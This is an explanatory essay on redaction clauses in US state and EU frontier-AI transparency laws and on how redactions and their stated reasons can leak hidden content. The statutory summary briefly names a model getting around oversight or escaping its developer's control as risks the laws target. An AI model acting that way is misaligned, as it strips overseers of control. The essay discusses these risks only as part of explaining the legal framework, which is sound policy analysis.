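# Redaction rules in AI transparency laws, and whether the reasons given for redactions reveal what they protect

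## What the laws let AI developers withhold and what they must say about it

AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish documents about the models' dangers and how the companies guard against them. California passed its law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December and rewrote it in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The European Union covers largely the same companies through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. Each regime lets developers withhold some material, since a complete account of how a company protects its models from theft would help someone steal them.

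A redaction removes a passage from a document before publication and shows that something is missing. The three state laws allow redactions only for certain purposes ("grounds"), such as protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity. They also require the developer to publish a description of what kind of material it removed and why (the "public justification"). This justification is awkward to write because readers need some detail to judge whether a redaction was proper, but the same detail may let them work out part of the hidden passage, a problem the state laws address in ten words of a longer sentence.

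### Who must publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only use other firms' models or build products on them. A bank running a chatbot on a rented model therefore has nothing to publish or redact under that law.

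Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which is an account of how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from its most capable models. SB 53 lists ten topics for it. They include:

- the capability thresholds at which the company would judge a model able to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards it then applies;
- the use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
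- the response to serious incidents;
- the risks of the company's own internal use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

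The second document is the transparency report, due whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller frontier developers, it contains a website, a contact mechanism, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, little of which anyone would want to redact. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under the framework. They may put all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that AI companies tend to publish with a new model.

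Much of this material consists of summaries and descriptions of an approach, so a developer can often leave out a sensitive detail when drafting it, without marking that anything is missing. The redaction clause does not mention such omissions. It also does not apply to what developers send to the state in confidence. Large developers must give California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

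### The California clause, phrase by phrase

Section 22757.12(f) lets developers redact the documents they publish under the section, and it imposes duties on those who do.

A redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the permitted interests, but the California Legislature did not define the word or assign any official to approve redactions in advance. On its face, the test is strict. It bars a developer from redacting a passage merely because it is embarrassing, and arguably from blacking out a whole paragraph when blacking out one number would protect the secret. But developers apply the test to their own redactions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the matching Illinois clause as letting developers exercise discretion in making redactions. That seems a fair account of how the clause will work day to day, though a court might one day hold a developer to the stricter reading.

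**The grounds.** There are five:

1. the developer's trade secrets;
2. the developer's cybersecurity;
3. public safety;
4. the national security of the United States;
5. compliance with federal or state law.

Trade secrets are the broadest of these grounds in practice, but the wording sets some limits. The first two grounds cover only the developer, so a supplier's or an outside evaluator's trade secret does not obviously qualify. The list also omits duties of confidence under foreign law, confidential business information that falls short of a trade secret, reputation, and fear of lawsuits.

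The act also has a broader exemption. It does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. At least on paper, a secrecy term in a defense contract could therefore remove both the duty to publish a passage and the duty to explain its absence.

The developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction. The statute defines neither term, but the natural reading is that character means what sort of material was removed and justification means why. In a hypothetical example, a developer blacks out a paragraph of its framework that gives the number of employees who can copy the model weights and names the system they use to do it. In its place the developer prints, "Details of internal access controls, withheld to protect our cybersecurity." The first half of that note gives the character of the redaction,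 and the second half gives the justification.

The developer must include the description "in any published version of the document", so a letter to a regulator would not satisfy the duty, and an explanation on a separate web page probably would not either. The clause uses the singular "the redaction", which suggests that each redaction needs its own description, though a developer could argue that one note is enough for ten similar redactions. The text does not require the developer to name the statutory ground, but it is hard to see how a developer could justify a redaction without naming one.

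The phrase "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction" deals with leaks, since a description can do some of the damage that the redaction was meant to prevent. If the invented developer had written "the small number of employees with unmonitored access to the weights", it would have given an attacker a reason to look for those employees.

The phrase excuses the developer from giving any detail that would defeat the redaction, but it requires any detail that would not. A developer that writes only "trade secret", when it could safely have written "a numerical threshold in a biology test, withheld as a trade secret", has given less than the clause requires. The developer may also leave out detail only because of the concerns behind that particular redaction. If the ground is cybersecurity, for example, the developer should not make the description vaguer to keep information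 from competitors.

The phrase sets no minimum for the description, so in an extreme case the concerns might permit none at all. Readers also can't tell whether a description is short because safety requires it or because the developer didn't bother to write more.

The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the clause does not say when the five years begin. It also gives nobody a right to see the information or a way to challenge a redaction. The state's Attorney General would have to obtain the text through general investigative powers or during a lawsuit, and would first need some reason to suspect that the redaction was improper.

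### How the ban on misleading statements applies

Subdivision (e), which comes just before the redaction clause, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

A public justification can fall under this ban, because it is a statement the developer publishes in a document about catastrophic risk. Suppose the hidden paragraph in the invented case records that the company's last review of access to the weights failed. A note reading "routine description of access controls" would mislead readers about how the company manages the risk of theft. "Withheld to protect our cybersecurity" might still be true, since an attacker could exploit the failure. The developer may give a vague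 reason but not a misleading one, even when the misleading one would protect the secret better.

Subdivision (e) probably doesn't cover every bad justification. If a developer labels an ordinary test procedure a trade secret, a court might well find that this is a claim about commercial value, not a statement about catastrophic risk. The redaction clause is a better basis for a case against that developer. The penalty section applies to a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", and a document that contains an unnecessary redaction, or doesn't describe a redaction, is arguably not compliant.

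SB 53's ban on misleading statements has an exception for honest mistakes, but its redaction clause does not. The exception covers statements that were both "made in good faith" and reasonable under the circumstances, and it applies only to "this subdivision", meaning subdivision (e). A developer that reasonably but wrongly believed a passage was a trade secret would not violate the ban by calling it one, but it might still have made a redaction that the law did not allow. SB 53 has no provision on how a court should treat that case.

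### Where the clause came from

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, handled redactions quite differently. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) passed both houses of the Legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to publish a redacted "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of the framework. They could make redactions "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets as the state's Civil Code defines them, or information that state or federal law makes confidential. Developers would have had to give the Attorney General the redacted copy and, on request, access to the full one, which they had to keep for as long as the model was available plus five years. The redaction provision did not require them to give the public reasons for their redactions.

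So the vetoed bill had a government reader and no public justification. SB 53 has a public justification and no government reader.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed a template for transparency laws on July 7, 2025. Its announcement, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), called for companies to publish their safety frameworks "subject to reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information". The accompanying *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* specified that companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. Companies would have to ensure that any "redactions or omissions" were "briefly identified and justified in the public version".

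That proposal was stricter than the law California enacted because it covered omissions as well as redactions and had no exception for reasons too sensitive to publish. But it was looser in letting developers withhold confidential business information, which is a wider category than trade secrets.

The dates make it doubtful that California took the idea from Anthropic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes the bill as amended on July 8, one day after Anthropic's announcement. That version already had the duty to describe the character and justification of redactions, the limit on that duty, and the five-year retention requirement. The two drafts may have shared a source, or their writers may have been in touch, but the documents do not show which.

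Legislators kept the clause that summer but weakened much of the bill around it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from September 11, lists the changes. Legislators dropped the independent audits that were to begin in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also removed the requirement to publish risk assessments of internal use, and instead required developers to file summaries confidentially with the state. Under the July version, developers would have published those assessments with redactions and reasons, but the public now gets neither the assessments nor any explanation of what is in them.

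### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's wording has become a template. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. A December 2025 presidential order against state AI rules has not stopped the three laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress would build a federal law on them.

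Many summaries of New York's law describe a version that never took effect. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and its Attorney General, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Hochul had approved the bill on condition that it be amended. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California.

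The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it from January 1, 2027. Its redaction clause copies California's almost word for word, including the five grounds for redaction, the duty to describe redactions, the limit on that duty and the five-year retention of unredacted material. The amended text removes officials' right to see unredacted protocols. It instead lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting rules, including one that would require developers to send it their frameworks, but leaves open whether those would be the full versions. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it, so New York's frameworks will probably contain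 more for developers to redact.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish frameworks and hire auditors start a year later. The redaction clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again repeats California's, but the Illinois law differs by requiring that an outside auditor have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of all published materials. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials at the developer's offices, forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

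The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the act, which includes the redaction clause. An auditor could therefore examine whether redactions were necessary and whether the reasons for them were adequate. The act does not require this, but it gives auditors the authority and the documents to do it.

The developer then publishes the audit report "with appropriate redactions" and sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If officials request access to the report, the same redactions are allowed. Another section exempts any unredacted audit report held by the Attorney General or the agency from public records requests, even though the audit provisions give them no right to one. The drafters may have expected developers to provide some voluntarily, or the exemption may be left over from an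 earlier draft.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Code of Practice offers one way to show compliance, but *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, 2025) explains that signing is optional and that providers may meet the Act's requirements by other means. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

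Under that chapter, a company gives its framework and its report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company publishes summarized versions only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove from those summaries material that would undermine its safety or security measures, as well as sensitive commercial information, a looser category than trade secrets. It does not have to publish reasons for the removals. Under the Code's separate Transparency chapter, the company must give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, but releasing it to the public is only recommended.

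| Law | Grounds for withholding | Must reasons be public? | Who may see the full text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer's trade secrets; developer's cybersecurity; public safety; US national security; compliance with federal or state law | Yes, as far as the concerns behind the redaction permit | No official has a right of access under the clause; the developer keeps the text for five years | $1 million per violation |
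| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 1, 2027) | Same five | Yes, with the same limit | As in California, though the new office may consider rules on sending it frameworks | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028) | Same five | Yes, with the same limit | The independent auditor; officials get a redacted audit report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
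| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Effectiveness of safety and security measures; sensitive commercial information | No | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act |

The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would face them. A developer that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, would risk 0.2 percent of that for a first violation. Smaller frontier developers may also use the redaction clause and must comply with it, but in all three states only large developers face civil penalties for improper documents.

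In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for those penalties. A researcher or journalist who suspects that a redaction is improper can complain but cannot sue under these laws. The developer's own safety staff are best placed to help an Attorney General, because they may have read the passage before it was redacted. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for critical safety risks when they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. New York's amended article contains no such protection.

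## How a redaction and its stated reason can reveal the hidden text

A redaction can leak information even if nobody recovers a word of the hidden text. A leak is any change, caused by what the developer published, in what a reader can reasonably believe about the withheld text. For example, a black bar and the note beside it leak information if they make a reader doubt that a company's model weights are secure.

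Some database researchers use an equally broad test. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a paper on databases that keep some records secret, criticizes protections that only stop outsiders from reconstructing the exact hidden data. Its own standard, "full deniability", requires that outsiders learn nothing about the hidden data. A document that follows the state AI laws can hardly meet that standard, because a developer that describes the character of a removed passage tells readers something about it. The practical questions are how much readers learn and whether it helps anyone do harm.

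### What a reader can learn from

Imagine that a developer publishes this invented passage in its frontier AI framework:

> Our March review of who can copy the model weights found [two lines removed to protect our cybersecurity, because publication would help an attacker before we finish repairs]. We have since moved the weights to new servers.

A reader has five things to work with:

1. Something is hidden. The review produced a result that the developer chose not to print.
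2. The gap has a position and a length. It follows the word "found", so it probably contains a result and not a description of the method, and "no problems" would not fill two lines.
3. The developer claimed cybersecurity as its ground. Had it claimed trade secrets, a reader would have guessed that the passage was more useful to a competitor than to an intruder.
4. The developer described a harm. The words about repairs all but confirm that the review found a fault and that the fault was still open at publication.
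5. The developer left other text visible. The move to new servers suggests that the fault had something to do with the old ones.

The state laws give the developer more freedom over the size of the gap and the surrounding text than over the note, but the surrounding text is easy to overlook. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* points out that withholding sensitive data is not enough when the rest of the data depends on it. For example, a developer might black out the number of engineers who can copy the weights, but mention elsewhere that it employs 400 engineers and that 388 of them have no access. A reader could then work out that the hidden number is 12.

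Readers can also infer hidden text by combining releases that each reveal little, a familiar worry in national security cases. Or they can recover the text from a badly prepared file or an earlier version of the document.

### How far a redaction should change a reader's estimate

How much a redaction reveals depends on how often developers make the same redaction when they have nothing bad to hide. In a hypothetical population, 10 percent of developers have a serious weakness in how they protect their weights. Those with the weakness redact the relevant passage 90 percent of the time. Those without it redact the passage 30 percent of the time, perhaps because it describes a system that a competitor would like to copy.

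Out of 10,000 documents, 1,000 come from developers with the weakness, and 900 of those contain the redaction. Another 2,700 redactions appear in the other 9,000 documents. A reader who sees the redaction should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the developer has the weakness from 10 percent to 25 percent, because 900 of the 3,600 redacted documents hide one. That is a substantial leak, but a journalist who reported every redaction as evidence of a weakness would be wrong three times out of four.

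The stated reason can reveal much more. Suppose that 80 percent of the redactions hiding a weakness come with a note about unfinished repairs, while only 2 percent of the other redactions do. That gives 720 documents with both the note and a weakness, and 54 with the note but no weakness. A reader who sees the note should put the chance of a weakness at about 93 percent.

Bayes' rule gives the general method. The reader starts with the odds of a weakness, here 1 to 9, and multiplies them by how many times more likely each published sign is if the weakness exists than if it doesn't. The redaction is three times as likely if the weakness exists (90 percent against 30 percent), which raises the odds to 1 to 3. The note is 40 times as likely (80 percent against 2 percent), which raises them further, to 40 to 3.

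| What the reader sees | Matching documents | Matching documents with the weakness | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| A redaction | 3,600 | 900 | 25% |
| A redaction with the note about repairs | 774 | 720 | 93% |
| A redaction with any other note | 2,826 | 180 | 6% |
| A redaction that every developer must make, with a standard note | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| A redaction that every developer must make, with a freely chosen note about repairs | 980 | 800 | 82% |

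If the law made every developer redact this passage and give the same reason, the estimate would stay at 10 percent, because readers could not learn anything about a particular developer from the redaction or the note. If the law required only the redaction and developers still chose their own reasons at the same rates, a note about repairs would still raise the estimate to 82 percent. California, New York and Illinois let developers choose both what to redact and what reason to give.

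Any other note lowers the reader's estimate to 6 percent, below where it started. A developer with a weakness therefore has a motive to choose a blander reason, which it is allowed to do as long as the reason isn't misleading. If enough of these developers did so, a bland reason would no longer lower the reader's estimate.

The percentages are invented, and real readers would have to guess them from documents they had already seen. A specialist who has read every available framework will guess better than a casual reader, so the same redaction can reveal more to the specialist.

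### Why a refusal can answer the question

Computer scientists encountered this problem in databases that answer statistical questions about people while keeping individual records private. A hospital might let researchers ask for averages and maximums but refuse any question whose answer would expose a patient's record. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) describes how the refusals themselves can expose the record.

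For example, a database might hold three secret numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and have already published that the largest is 9. Someone then asks for the larger of *a* and *b*. If the answer is 9, the person learns nothing new about *c*, which could be anything up to 9. If the answer is less than 9, *c* must be 9, because one of the three has to be. To protect *c*, the database could be set to reply when the answer is 9 and refuse when it is lower. But it would then refuse only when *c* is 9, so anyone who got a refusal would know the value of *c*.

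A refusal can do even more damage. Suppose the database has published that the three numbers add up to 15, and someone asks for the largest. Any answer above 5 leaves many possibilities open, but an answer of exactly 5 means that all three numbers are 5. If the database refuses to answer only in that case, the refusal reveals all three numbers.

Kenthapadi and colleagues distinguish two tasks. The first is to check whether a set of past questions and true answers has already exposed someone. The second is to decide whether to answer each new question as it arrives. A method that works for the first task can fail at the second because it doesn't account for what people learn from refusals.

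Under their remedy, "simulatable auditing", the database decides whether to refuse a question using only the earlier questions, the answers it has already given and the wording of the new question, not the new question's true answer. In the example, it refuses because the answer would expose *c* for some sets of three numbers with a maximum of 9, such as 4, 6 and 9. The person asking could have predicted the refusal from the same information, so it reveals nothing about *c*. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed a mechanism with the same aim that handles a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

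The price is that the database also refuses when *a* is 9 and an answer would have done no harm.

A developer that redacts the results of its security reviews only when they are bad behaves like the first database. To follow the remedy, it would have to decide before each review to redact the result, whatever it turns out to be, and print the same note each time. A reader who knew the policy would then expect the redaction and learn nothing from it about the result.

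This is hard to justify under California's clause, because a redaction must be "necessary" and hiding a clean result protects nothing by itself. The developer could reply that if it hid only the bad results, the gaps would identify them. That argument seems logically sound to me, but the statute does not settle whether it would make redacting clean results "necessary".

### When readers take silence as bad news

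A developer that hides good and bad results alike also gets no credit for the good ones, so a developer with a clean review will be tempted to publish it. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed the consequences of this temptation. Their argument, known as unravelling, concerns a seller who knows a product's quality, can prove it at no cost, and can stay silent but cannot lie.

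Suppose ten companies' models each get a different score from 1 to 10 on a safety test, where 10 is the safest. If readers assume that a silent company is average, at 5.5, every company with a score of 6 or more gains by publishing. Readers then know that the silent companies scored between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish too. The average among the rest falls to 2, and the company with 3 publishes. The company with 2 follows, since readers would otherwise put it at 1.5. Only the company with a score of 1 is still silent, and readers can infer its score from its silence.

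The same pressure would change the numbers in the redaction example, where developers without a weakness redacted the passage 30 percent of the time. If most of those who redacted it started publishing it to avoid suspicion, and the redaction rate fell to 5 percent, a redaction would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a weakness to 67 percent instead of 25.

In practice, silence is often less damning than this. One reason, which the accounting scholar Ronald Dye gave in 1985, is that readers may not know whether the company has anything to disclose, so a company with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test.

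In an invented example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a quarter of companies never run the test, and companies that score below about 33 stay silent. Half of the silent companies are then untested, with an expected score of 50, and the other half have scores averaging about 17. Readers therefore estimate a silent company's score at about 33, the average of the two groups. A tested company looks better by publishing only if it scored above that estimate, so one that scored 30 stays silent.

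A redaction shows that the developer has something to withhold. An omission conceals this, as does a neither-confirm-nor-deny reply, in which an organization refuses to say whether the requested information exists. A developer with bad news therefore has a reason to omit it rather than redact it, but the state redaction clauses do not mention omission.

Readers shouldn't assume the worst about redacted text. The seller in Grossman's and Milgrom's models loses nothing by disclosing, but a developer might hide an excellent result because the details would help a competitor or an attacker. Readers can conclude less from a stated reason when it allows more innocent explanations for the redaction.

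### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicly described a secret while trying not to reveal it. Their statement was voluntary and had no blacked-out text, but outsiders read it and the government's related announcements much as they might read a redacted framework.

The secret concerned the mathematics behind internet security. The older RSA method relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem and use shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer would break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" replacements.

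In November, outsiders were in the position Dye described. They had heard rumours that AI companies were withholding dangerous results, but could not tell whether the results existed. On November 28, Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) gave a reason to suspect that the results did not exist.

The US National Security Agency removed that doubt four days later. In a press release, NSA (2026) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It did not name the affected algorithms. The same day, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three federal bodies that lead on cybersecurity, said in a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

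The NSA also published technical advice listing algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list covered elliptic curves other than two large ones, so it included the widely used 256-bit curves. It left out RSA, which the NSA accepted as a stopgap. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), written the same day by the maintainer of a widely used cryptography library, concluded from this that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) used similar reasoning to conclude that AI systems had probably made no progress on factoring, since the NSA still accepted RSA.

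Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same large curve and RSA key size, so Hurst would have expected to see them "with or without a new attack". In terms of the probability example, a list that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's estimate. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, argued that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so leaving one out doesn't mean that it is insecure. Valsorda had other evidence, though. The NSA had also accepted a widely available hybrid method that it had previously advised against, which suggested unusual haste.

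In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in algorithms while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or say how much weaker the algorithms had become, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government on what to disclose, and they argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

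The companies also said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, not in particular programs, and that they had nothing to do with the papers Anthropic had published on November 30 about lattices, another branch of cryptography. Hurst had left open whether those papers prompted the government's warning. The companies added that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. This suggests that they affect the older methods those standards will replace. Because the NSA also continued to accept RSA, elliptic curves became the leading candidate.

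Rumours suggested the same thing. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that a common 256-bit curve was "broken" in the cryptographer's sense of the word. By December 6, Cook (2026), in *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, was relaying a rumour that a curve's security in bits was a third of its size, not half. For a 256-bit curve, that would reduce security from 128 bits to about 85, and an attacker's work by a factor of roughly seven trillion. These reports may share a source, and neither the companies nor the government had confirmed them.

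In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026), an outsider, used the same clues to speculate about a different secret. Wang noticed that the algorithms on the NSA's 2015 list had apparently survived the new discovery, and suspected that the agency had known of the weakness when it drew up the list. This is a guess, but it shows how a list of what is safe can lead readers to ask why those items were chosen.

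The vagueness also did harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, according to Soghoian. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that cryptocurrencies plunged while cybersecurity stocks soared. Some of these beliefs were probably wrong. More detail would have corrected them but might also have shown attackers where to look.

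Attackers learned something useful even without the details. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggests a third with a good enough model might do the same.

A few months earlier, in July, Anthropic had named the algorithms in which its model found weaknesses, a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a reduced version of the AES cipher. It explained that the attacks did not affect any systems in use. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes both. If a company names the algorithm when a weakness is harmless and withholds the name when it is not, it follows a refusal rule like the first database's, and readers who know the pattern can treat a missing name as a warning. The missing name in December revealed little only because the companies had already admitted that the affected cryptography protects the internet.

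### When a reason gives nothing useful away

A stated reason reveals nothing about the hidden passage if the developer would have used the same words whatever the passage said. A reason that does reveal something is still harmless if the reader already knew the information or nobody can act on it.

Readers who had followed the story and believed the earlier reports learned little from the companies' December statement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, notes that the statement confirmed what the Financial Times had reported two days earlier. Britain's cybersecurity agency had also told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use.

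But a reader who had dismissed them as rumour learned a good deal. A developer therefore can't show that a reason is harmless just by finding the same information online. It has to consider what the people it is worried about already believed, and how much an official confirmation would add. An intelligence service with its own mathematicians may have known about a weakness for years before a criminal group first learns of it from the note.

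Other reasons are harmless because they describe something that any reader would have expected. If a developer writes "names of the staff who hold the server keys, withheld for their safety", an attacker learns that the document named them, but could already have assumed that somebody holds the keys. In the invented framework passage, the developer could have written "results of the access review, withheld to protect our cybersecurity". The visible text already mentions the review, so this description adds almost nothing. However, an attacker could act on the words about unfinished repairs, because they describe the condition of this developer's security at a particular time.

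## Choosing what to redact, rewrite or leave out

What a document leaks depends mostly on which words the developer removes, and its staff choose those words before anyone writes a reason for the redaction. SB 53 requires redactions to be necessary but gives no method for deciding which ones are. A few weeks before the law took effect, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under it. The law firm ZwillGen's guide, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), leaves the choice to legal teams and warns them against redacting so much that the disclosure is no longer useful. Lawyers will need help with this choice from colleagues who know what an attacker could do with a given sentence.

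### Working through one passage

It is easier to decide one passage at a time. This invented example comes from the draft of a transparency report, with the dangerous details replaced by brackets:

> We gave 40 biology graduates a written planning task called [name of task]. The half who had the model's help scored 12 points higher than the others. We would treat a gap of 20 points as dangerous. Most of the gap came from [one step in the task]. An outside laboratory wrote the task and supplied it under a confidentiality agreement.

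1. Find the statutory item that the passage answers. A large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The 12-point gap is a result, and the last sentence covers the outside evaluator. No item calls for the name of the task. If staff remove the only text that answers an item, the report may be incomplete.

2. Name the harm that publication would cause, and who could cause it. Someone planning an attack could learn from the bracketed step where the model is most useful. Another developer could train its model on the named task, which would spoil the task as a test. It is hard to think of anyone who could do harm with the numbers 12 and 20. A critic might use them to argue that the model came too close to the limit, but SB 53 doesn't allow redactions to avoid criticism.

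3. Check whether the information is already public. Staff should search the company's own papers, job advertisements and earlier system cards, as well as the laboratory's website. If the information is generally known, it can't be a trade secret. The search settles less when the worry is safety or security, since official confirmation can still help an attacker who had only heard a rumour.

4. Choose the ground that matches the harm. For the bracketed step, that is public safety. The name of the task is more difficult, because any trade secret in it belongs to the laboratory. If no ground fits, the developer can't redact the detail, though it may not have to publish it either.

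5. Remove the smallest part that prevents the harm. Here, that is the few words describing the step. Staff can test the cut by putting words back until the harm returns, and should then read the rest of the document for anything that would fill the gap.

The published version might read:

> We gave 40 biology graduates a written planning task. Half had the model's help, and they scored 12 points higher than the others. We would treat a gap of 20 points as dangerous. Most of the 12-point gap came from [redacted]. An outside laboratory wrote the task.

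Readers can still see the result and how far it fell below the limit. They can also object that 40 people may be too few to tell a 12-point gap from a 20-point one. Blacking out the whole paragraph would have hidden all of this to protect one phrase.

The name of the task has also gone, but without a mark, because the developer rewrote the first sentence.

### Alternatives to a black box

Suppose that a draft framework says that 12 engineers can copy the model weights, and the developer doesn't want to publish the number.

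| Choice | What the developer publishes | Does SB 53 require a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | "[Redacted] engineers can copy the weights." | Yes |
| General description | "Only engineers who need the weights for their work can copy them." | Probably not |
| Range | "Between 10 and 49 engineers can copy the weights." | Probably not |
| Delay | Nothing now, and the number once it is out of date | Probably not, but the law sets publication deadlines |
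| Omission | Nothing | Probably not |

Almost any company could have written the general description, so it reveals little confidential information but also gives readers little to assess. California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, has produced some very general disclosures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a brief statement from Google that covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. The paper also quotes an objection that disclosure would give others a "roadmap" to how companies like xAI develop their models. A detailed account of training data might well help a competitor, but the public can't learn much about any one product from a single statement that covers so many.

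Replacing a number with a range keeps some of the information. The developer should choose its bands before it looks at the figure, since "between 11 and 13" reveals nearly everything and "fewer than 1,000" could describe either a careful company or a careless one. Bands can also reveal more over time. If the framework gives "10 to 49" one year and "50 to 249" the next, readers know that the number has risen to at least 50.

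Ranges work badly for results close to a limit. In the biology example, "between 5 and 25 points" would hide whether the model had reached the danger level of 20, which is the main thing a reader needs to know.

Delaying publication makes sense when the harm it could cause is temporary, such as the risk from a fault that engineers are repairing. The working group that advised California's governor on AI policy recommended giving advance notice of specific vulnerabilities to those who can fix them (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis). The group thought developers could publish general details of risks without undermining security.

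Under SB 53, a transparency report is due by the day the model is released, and a materially changed framework is due within 30 days of the change. If a repair takes longer, the developer can redact the passage and restore it afterwards. The clause doesn't expressly require developers to restore anything, but it would be hard to call a redaction "necessary" in a new edition once the danger has passed.

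### Omitting a detail without giving a reason

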